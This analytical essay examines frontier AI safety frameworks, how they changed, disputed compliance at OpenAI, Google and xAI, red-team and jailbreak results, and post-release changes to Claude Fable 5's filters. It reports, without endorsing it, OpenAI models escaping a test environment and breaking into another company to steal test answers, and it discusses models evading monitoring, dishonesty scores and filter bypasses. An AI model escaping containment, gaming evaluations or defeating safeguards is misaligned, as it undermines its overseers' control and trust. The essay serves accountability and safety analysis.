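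Google DeepMind's texts mostly became stricter. Its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, of May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" but did not settle which safeguards each would require. The second, of February 2025, recommended a level of security for each. It also introduced a review of the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the general release of any model that reached a critical level. The third, of September 2025, extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that can greatly accelerate AI research. It also added a critical level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The texts may have become stricter partly because the first framework committed the company to so little. A company that starts with an outline can tighten it for some time before reaching promises as demanding as those Anthropic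 made early and then withdrew.

### Clauses about rivals

All three companies have written their competitors into their rules.

| Framework | Situation | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | A rival has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to regulate |
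| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements after confirming the change in risk and announcing it; must stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | May not adopt some protections itself |
| Anthropic, since 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all rivals with comparable models have strong safeguards | Must meet a high standard in the first case and match its rivals in the second, delaying models if necessary |

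The clauses in Anthropic's policy loosened steadily from 2023 to 2026. Williams and Freund point out in a footnote that the 2023 exception was for an extreme emergency. A year later, an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards was enough to invoke it. In 2026 the exception became the default, and Anthropic adopts strict safeguards if its rivals do.

This reversal matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that they have adequate safeguards. Under the old policy, it would have to keep its own strict safeguards, because it couldn't establish that a rival had fallen short. Under the new one, it would have that duty only if it had strong evidence that all relevant rivals were safe. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations have arisen, so in practice the change favours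 flexibility over strict safeguards.

The clauses also interact, since a single careless developer could both give OpenAI grounds to adjust its requirements and relieve Anthropic of its duty to match the others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, restraint can survive because each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. These clauses give companies a similar way to respond to each other, but safeguards are much harder to observe than releases, and none of the clauses requires an outsider to confirm that a rival has fallen short. OpenAI's conditions come closest to a check, since OpenAI must announce the adjustment and share information showing that it remains more protective than the rival.

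### Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0

Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, described the rewrite for CNN as a response to competition. The rewrite came in the same week that the US defence secretary threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed its limits on military use, but they found no clear link to the threat. Karnofsky's account makes a link unlikely, because he had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He has publicly defended the change at length and is well placed to know what happened, but he is also an interested party, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president.

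Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He saw them as a way to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give governments tested practices to turn into law, and build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal, and that METR's original proposal included an escape clause in case others raced ahead. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for letting people believe it had made a binding commitment.

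Karnofsky's example of the old policy working is protection against jailbreaks. Building filters that resist attack takes cooperation across a company. Engineers have to fit the filters into the product and keep them cheap to run, other staff have to deal with customers who complain about false positives or ask for exemptions, and partners who sell the model have to run the same filters. Many of these people have other priorities. The work got done because the policy made robust filters a public goal and one officer followed every decision that affected them. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy. He recalls that when staff proposed changing a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain this in its next published report. He is less sure that the result was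 worth all the effort.

At the higher levels, however, the policy implied that the next important thresholds would require protection against theft by states, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or accepting restrictions with much the same effect. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026) supports this view by citing a report from the research organisation RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable state attackers is currently impossible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky found that a goal nobody expected to reach did not motivate people. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the threshold stayed far away.

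The policy also put pressure on the evaluations. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, a major sacrifice that, in Karnofsky's view, would do little for the public. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think it led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

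Another problem was what Karnofsky calls the grey zone. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, despite efforts that included an expensive randomised trial, it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic adds that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The original plan had assumed that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments. Karnofsky argues that a company that pauses in the grey zone will look alarmist, and that its rivals will treat the pause as an opportunity. He allows that a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation, but doesn't believe anyone can specify that situation well enough to commit to pausing in advance.

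He considered leaving the old text alone and using its escape clause when the time came. He rejected this because it would have taught other companies that they could drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. Revising the text beforehand would at least let the company explain its reasons. Keeping the old text would also have left staff with two incompatible plans, one for making the risk low and one for what they could achieve.

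The testimony about pressure is valuable because it reflects poorly on the company. It shows how a developer might reinterpret a rule. The stricter the requirements that apply once a model crosses a threshold, the more staff want to find that it hasn't. Removing those requirements relieves the pressure but also removes most of the protection. The alternative is to keep them and let somebody outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 is only a small step in that direction, since it requires outside review only for extremely capable models and only when Anthropic has cut important information from the public report.

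### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it wouldn't keep its commitments. He still holds that it broke promises people had relied on, and that admitting this doesn't cancel the consequences. He argues that it will now be harder for anyone to trust the company's next commitment, or for laboratories and governments to coordinate around such commitments. If Anthropic can't keep a promise like this, other companies can ask why they should make one. He also notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. This may matter because players in Vanberg's experiment felt bound by their own promises, but not by expectations that someone else's promise had created.

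One reader of Karnofsky's defence recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had said that the policy tied the company to the mast and had contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not advancing AI capabilities. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. The first reader agreed that Karnofsky himself had always been clear with him.

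The texts can settle part of this dispute. The commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models appeared at the front of version 2.2, while Williams and Freund found the exception for rivals in a footnote. A careful reader would have known the promise was conditional, but most people would reasonably have taken it as firm. The broad exception also dates only from 2024, so anyone who joined the company or supported it because of the original policy had relied on a version with an exception for emergencies and little else. The texts don't record what employees said in private conversations, so that part of the dispute depends on testimony.

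It is harder to say whether this was time inconsistency. Anthropic acted before the commitment had forced it to stop anything, and its leaders had since discovered that the evaluations were ambiguous and the higher safeguards out of reach. But the stated reason for dropping the pause is that rivals might race ahead, which was foreseeable in 2023, and Karnofsky doesn't regard the lack of regulation as recent news either. The people who wrote the first policy considered other developers and chose to allow an exception only in an emergency, which suggests they would have objected at the time to the general exception of 2026.

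Williams and Freund reached a mixed verdict. They first reacted negatively because dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model in breach of a public promise would cause a scandal, but releasing it with a report explaining the decision probably wouldn't. They became more favourable as they studied the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise that it would have used the exception to avoid keeping. They also value the new reports, which cover models the public never sees. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own work. They think it could have promised more without waiting for rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models. They also worry that other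 companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports.

Their point about honesty is convincing. A promise that its maker intends to escape misleads the people who rely on it, so withdrawing it openly is an improvement. But the old commitment may have influenced decisions even if Anthropic would never have paused. In Karnofsky's own example of the filters, staff worked hard to meet a standard partly because missing it would have been embarrassing. He thinks embarrassment will be enough for the new goals too, and some early evidence supports this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters almost three months before the target date of January 1, 2027. Since Anthropic chose goals that it expected to achieve, meeting one early is weaker evidence than meeting a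 goal someone else set.

### Looser texts and stricter practice

Comparing versions of a company's safety rules shows when a rule changed and in which direction. It can also reveal suspicious timing, as with the security standard of May 2025. Counting the changes is of little use because the end of the commitment to pause outweighs several improvements in reporting. The texts are a poor guide to what a company does, since it may not follow even a strict rule. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had missed some requirements of its first policy.

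In November 2026, nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, Anthropic nonetheless delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Its published policy set no such fixed delay. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange the month before in which a critic gave version 3 as one of his reasons for doubting the company. Dario Amodei replied by listing things it had done at its own expense, including using very aggressive biology filters and holding back its model Mythos.

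A voluntary delay is hard to check, and the company can end it whenever it likes. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The post still accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement can have legal consequences.

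## Whether the rules were followed when a release was due

Outsiders can check a company's conduct more easily when a release triggers a published rule, because the rule's wording, the release date and often the test results are public. Between August 2025 and February 2026, critics accused xAI, Google and OpenAI of releasing models without doing what their own safety frameworks required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has documented all three disputes on Watchtower, its tracker of changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them.

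### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but couldn't rule it out.

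The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which was still in force, listed what a High rating in cybersecurity requires, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and one that is also good at hacking might get around the company's own monitoring. The requirement has no further condition, but the risk description in the next column mentions this danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

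OpenAI based its defence on that phrase. It wrote in the system card that it had recently realised the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. It also admitted that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a formal report on these safeguards, because it was not immediate enough to prevent harm.

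The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and therefore violating a California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the group's argument that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Midas added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the rule. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed its judgment about autonomy. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

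The framework's text favours the critics, though not decisively. It lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough. If a lack of autonomy exempted a model from the requirement, there would be little reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement. On this reading, OpenAI could still have argued that the model wasn't autonomous, but only in a safeguards report that set out the evidence, its limitations and the remaining risk.

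Another part of the framework helps OpenAI's case. Its section on long-range autonomy calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High in any category. Read literally, this would cover every model that OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025, even those with little autonomy. Given the section's heading, the requirement may have been written with only autonomous models in mind. A critic could instead conclude that OpenAI had failed to meet the requirement for months.

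Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company treated two similar uncertainties differently. It couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous at hacking, so it assumed the model was. It had no reliable test for long-range autonomy either, but it assumed the model fell short on that. The same system card reports that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

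The dispute concerns only one of the safeguards that a High rating requires. OpenAI had spent months on protections against misuse by customers, and launched the model with identity checks for people who often used its riskier functions and a two-stage filter for cybersecurity requests.

The argument resumed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Other critics thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer questions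 about the threshold, but promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Johnston conceded that the definition of Critical left room for dispute.

This incident shows the danger of waiting for proof of autonomy before adding safeguards. It doesn't settle who was right in February, because it involved different models and happened during an evaluation, whereas the disputed rule covers large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI has since begun monitoring for misalignment whenever its Astra model is used as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors can trigger a security response that interrupts the model.

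### Google's updated Deep Think

Google's dispute began a week after OpenAI's. On February 12, 2026, the company updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for especially hard problems. The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, described a "major upgrade" and reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but included no safety results.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires the company to carry out a further risk assessment if a new version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google doesn't have to repeat steps for which an earlier assessment is still appropriate.

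Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account. Gemini 3 Pro had scored only 31.1% on the same test, so the group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out additional evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a short report on a model's abilities and safety. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that people had therefore used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

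The new card, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), makes the inference plausible. It describes a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", in which the model reached none of the critical capability levels in Google's framework. The model did pass the alert threshold for cybersecurity, which is set lower to give early warning, but Gemini 3 Pro had already passed it. With Deep Think, the model was no better at hacking, and it did considerably worse once Google counted the cost of running it. By Google's own tests, the missing results were not alarming.

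Google's first answer had some basis. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) presents Deep Think as an optional setting of that model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was developed from Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing 84.6% with 31.1% also exaggerates the effect of the update, because it compares a mode built for difficult problems with the ordinary model. Still, it is hard to see how a company can advertise a major upgrade and also maintain that performance hasn't materially increased.

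Whether Google broke its rule depends on when it did the additional evaluations, and the card gives no date more exact than February. The framework requires an assessment but doesn't require Google to publish it at release. Its main disclosure promise is that Google will aim to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with. So the evidence shows that Google published its results late, but not that it skipped the tests. The delay also departed from Google's earlier practice, since its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) had covered a previous version of the mode separately. A commentary on the April 2026 revision, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that it makes clearer when the company reassesses new versions.

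### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its deadline under commitments made at an AI summit in Seoul. Under the framework, xAI would deploy a model only if it had a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK.

MASK gives a model a reason to say something false and separately asks what it believes. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model, given such a reason, contradicts what it says without one.

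About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% and doesn't mention the 50% limit. xAI argued that the result posed no serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. It suggested that the high rate might be partly due to its safety training, which taught the model to answer anything that didn't show clear harmful intent.

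The framework had no exception for coding models. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. xAI's reasoning is also inconsistent. Earlier in the card, xAI says it ran most of its usual tests because people could use the model for general chat.

This is the clearest breach of the three, and the timing makes it worse. xAI must have known when it published the limit that a coding model was nearly ready, and nothing in the card suggests that it learned anything about such models in the following week. If it thought the limit shouldn't apply to them, it could have written that into the framework.

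The breach mainly shows how little weight the company gave to its own rule. It is much weaker evidence that the model was dangerous. Telling a tourist about mammoths when instructed to promote a zoo is very different from sabotaging a developer's controls, and a model could pass MASK and still pursue aims of its own. A limit of 50% is also very lenient.

xAI's next results were closer to the limit. Its next model, Grok 4 Fast, can answer with or without a reasoning step, as xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) explains. On Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for customers of its cloud service, the dishonesty rate is 47% with reasoning and 63% without. Whether the model met the limit therefore depends on which setting counts. Gallagher gives 49% for the later Grok 4.1 Thinking. (She calls this an honesty rate, but her comparison with the limit makes sense only if she means dishonesty.)

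Two scores just below 50% could reflect real improvement, training aimed at the test, or choosing the most favourable setting. Changes to the test would make later scores harder to compare. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the developer's newer name, lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records that the company corrected its MASK results five days after the card's original date.

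### How long testers had

A company can also follow every rule and still leave too little time for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. In the framework it published the same month, OpenAI argued that more frequent releases require automated tests, with occasional deeper investigations to check that the results are valid. This approach is reasonable for known dangers, but automated tests cover only the weaknesses their designers thought of.

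Outside testers had a week with two Claude models in 2025, and SecureBio had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both of these later periods were shorter than the months OpenAI's testers once had, but they involved different companies and kinds of test, so they don't show whether testing times are still falling.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported how many hours red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) worked, rather than how many days of access they had. They spent 3,526 hours on the second stage of the cybersecurity filter between December 2025 and January 2026. The filter was attached to earlier models during this testing, and OpenAI adjusted it several times. One group spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a safeguard on many different requests, and found six that worked on every sample request. Another spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous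 material that the filter missed, and found 132 cases.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work, while OpenAI's red-teamers had needed about 229 hours for each of their six. The institute's jailbreak succeeded at least once in 200 tries on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the institute's method relied on repeated attempts. But OpenAI observed that more skilled groups found jailbreaks faster, which suggests that total hours are a poor measure of how thorough a test was.

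More time might not have changed the decision to release. OpenAI judged that the six jailbreaks did not justify delaying the release, because it had other safeguards and would fix the weaknesses. Its framework requires it to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but the system card gives none for resistance to jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell how bad the results would have had to be to delay the launch.

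Giving testers only a few days doesn't breach OpenAI's rules either, though the testers have grounds to complain about the quality of their work. The company promises outside evaluation of a model's capabilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The framework sets no minimum time for testing.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

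In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 54%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

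A zero means that the search found no adequate public evidence, not that it found a breach. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security could score zero on protecting its weights if it kept the details secret. Apple had signed less than six months before the cutoff, and some companies developed few models whose weights needed protecting.

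High scores are hard to interpret too. A company could earn a point with its own account of what it had done, and some indicators, such as advancing AI safety research, are easy for any large developer to meet. A company might also have done the same work without promising to. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and regular reports on how companies have met them, partly to show whether the promises changed anything. Their study assessed companies at only one point, the end of 2024, so it can't show whether any company's practice weakened over time.

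Later counts have mostly measured whether companies wrote the frameworks they had promised. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that companies had fallen short of the commitments 16 of them made at the 2024 Seoul summit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 20 companies had since signed those commitments and 12 had published a policy. Citing the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Gallagher notes that outside assessments of whether companies follow these policies were still limited.

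### Why three cases don't give a rate

Gallagher concludes that companies seem to set aside their safety commitments when these conflict with a release. The three disputes fit that conclusion, but they are the cases a watchdog would be expected to find, because it has nothing to report when a company runs the required tests, gets an unremarkable result and releases the model.

Estimating how often companies follow their safety rules from the number of known breaches requires knowing what share of breaches watchdogs find. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that developers make 100 releases a year to which some safety rule applies, and that watchdogs find three breaches. If watchdogs find every breach, companies follow their rules 97% of the time. If watchdogs find only one in ten, there were about 30 breaches and the rate is about 70%.

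Watchdogs' findings also depend on what companies disclose. Critics know about Grok Code Fast 1 because xAI published the score, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centres on a note in OpenAI's own system card. A more secretive company would have attracted less criticism for the same conduct. The White House study has the opposite bias, because it rewards companies for publishing. OpenAI's openness helped it come first in that study but also gave the Midas Project much of its evidence.

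The companies' own verdicts are no better a measure, because in each dispute the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its rule meant. OpenAI could cite the approval of its Safety Advisory Group, but that group consists of OpenAI leaders. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a release.

There is sometimes evidence that a company followed its rules. OpenAI accepted the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex without proof that the model deserved it, and the safeguards inconvenienced customers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about three quarters of the answers flagged by the second stage of the filter were false positives. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, even if this sometimes blocked low-risk use. A list of alleged breaches would omit this evidence, although the disputed breach concerns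 the same release.

A fairer method would be to choose a rule first and then check every release it covers, including the uneventful ones. Outsiders can already try this with xAI's limit, because it is a number and the company has published scores for several models. They can't check OpenAI's rule on autonomy or Google's on material increases in performance this way until the companies define those terms more precisely or let someone else decide when they apply.

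## How the filters on Claude Fable 5 changed after release

The disputes over xAI, Google and OpenAI were about what each company had done by the day of a release. Developers can also change a model's filters after release, and outsiders usually learn little about it. The changes to Claude Fable 5's filters are better documented than most. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and changed the filters on it and its two successors at least five times over the next five months.

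| Date in 2026 | Change | Direction | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Release with broad filters and one hidden restriction | Tighter than on earlier models | Anthropic's own choice |
| June 11 | Hidden restriction becomes visible | More open, probably less accurate | Researchers and developers |
| July 1 | Return after suspension with a new cybersecurity filter | Tighter, with more false positives | US government |
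| August 7 | Retrained biology filter | Narrower; more accurate, according to Anthropic | Users |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 may search for software flaws | Looser in scope, partly more accurate | Developers and business customers |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests | More accurate, according to Anthropic | Probably users |

### A broad filter for a quick release

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with stricter filters. Anthropic had offered the first model of this class only to a small group of organisations, because it was so good at finding flaws in software. To put Fable 5 on general sale, Anthropic added filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

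Fable 5's biology filter passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, whereas earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research, and about how much practical science the model could now do. In one test, models of this class did better than specialised programs at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task.

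The filter was also broad because Anthropic put coverage ahead of precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly" (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). The company later estimated that waiting for much better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The rushed filter was crude but strict, probably because it is easier to train a filter to recognise biology than to recognise dangerous biology. The fallback made this more tolerable, since someone with a harmless question still got an answer from a capable model.

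On average, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, though a biologist would see fallbacks constantly and a novelist might never see one. For developers who built their own products on Fable 5, the default was to block a flagged request outright, so a false positive could stop an automated job unless they had set up a fallback.

The cybersecurity filter did well in tests before release, but testers could sometimes get past it. It flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a benchmark that involves attacking a browser component, though nobody tried to evade the filter in that test. An automated attacker that did try to evade the safeguards completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. Human testers at the UK AI Security Institute got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks within hours. After about two more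 days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one.

### The hidden restriction

A fourth safeguard made Fable 5's answers less useful, without telling the user, when the user asked for help with developing frontier AI models, such as designing chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It has since replaced the system card's wording on this safeguard, but Willison (2026) quotes the original.

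In the system card, the company said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that it also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from overtaking the US. The restriction had an obvious commercial benefit too, since it gave Anthropic a way to enforce its terms, which already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude.

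Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected their objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy would strengthen the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. The safeguard affected a small share of traffic, but that offered little reassurance because no user could tell whether a poor answer came from the model's limits or the safeguard.

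Anthropic agreed in about a day to make the hidden safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can be narrower, which had let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests on cybersecurity and biology already did.

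This is unusually direct evidence that a release schedule influenced the choice of safeguard. It is not clearly a case of loosening, because the restriction still covered the same subject. Users could now see a notice when the filter triggered, but so could anyone trying to evade it. Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the whole category.

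### Suspension and a stricter filter

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of the dispute, Anthropic says that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the cybersecurity filter and got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

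Anthropic considered this a minor bypass. In its tests, weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration. The government evidently took the matter more seriously. Anthropic's tests are relevant evidence, but the company had a stake in the result because it couldn't sell its best model until the dispute was over.

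Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce. The new filter did tighten the safeguards, but if Anthropic was right about the bypass, it inconvenienced programmers and prevented very little harm.

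Anthropic also explained what it calls the safety margin. It sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they are more likely to catch harmful ones that look similar. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that only partly works may get only the harmless requests in the margin past the filter. Anthropic confirmed in a later post that it can adjust the size of the margin, though a smaller one that blocks fewer harmless requests would also miss more harmful ones.

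### The biology filter narrows

Biology users waited longer for a change. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, wrote at the launch that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy". Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the overblocking had become a running joke and users were reporting sessions that stopped mid-task.

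Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that a new filter had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Fable 5 would now answer far more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and help doctors with more clinical work. It would still hand over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't yet use it for research.

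Constantin called this a loosening in a headline, and Anthropic called it an improvement. Both descriptions can be right. The filter is looser in the sense that it now applies to fewer requests. But Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules that define harmful and harmless content, asking experts inside and outside the company to comment, producing new training data and retraining the filter, instead of just raising the cutoff. Even this slower process doesn't guarantee an unchanged catch rate, because a company can make a filter more lenient while retraining it.

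The change also broke no promise, because Anthropic had said at launch that the filter was too broad and that it hoped to narrow it as soon as possible. Anyone relying on the original filter knew it was temporary. But Anthropic set no condition for narrowing it. It could have promised to wait until a new filter caught at least as many harmful requests as the old one, and let outsiders check.

The model that answers flagged biology requests also changed, which counts of fallbacks wouldn't reveal. In June these requests went to Opus 4.8, and by August they went to its successor, Opus 5. The system card had said that requests would go to the latest Opus model, and Anthropic considers Opus 5 much less useful than Fable 5 to someone planning harm. But a fallback protects people only to the extent that the second model is less dangerous. If Opus 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8, as one would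 expect of a newer model, a harmful request that the filter catches now gets a more capable answer than it did in June.

### Two ways to cut false positives by 85%

The earlier invented example, with 100 harmful requests in a million, also shows why an 85% drop in false alarms isn't enough to tell whether the filter became weaker. Suppose the original filter still catches 95 of the harmful requests but flags 5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, producing 49,995 false alarms. If a replacement flags only 0.75% of the harmless requests, or about 7,499, false alarms fall by 85%. The developer could get this result by training a better classifier or by keeping the old one and raising its cutoff.

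| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Total fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Better classifier | 95 | 5 | 7,499 | 7,594 |
| Old classifier, higher cutoff | 80 | 20 | 7,499 | 7,579 |

Total fallbacks fall by 84.8% with the better classifier and by 84.9% with the higher cutoff. Ordinary users would be equally pleased with both, but the higher cutoff lets through four times as many harmful requests. Those 15 extra misses barely change the total because it includes thousands of false alarms.

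Measuring both filters' catch rates and false positive rates on the same requests would tell the two apart. A few hundred harmful test requests would be plenty to distinguish a 95% catch rate from an 80% one, and the developer could publish the rates while keeping the requests secret.

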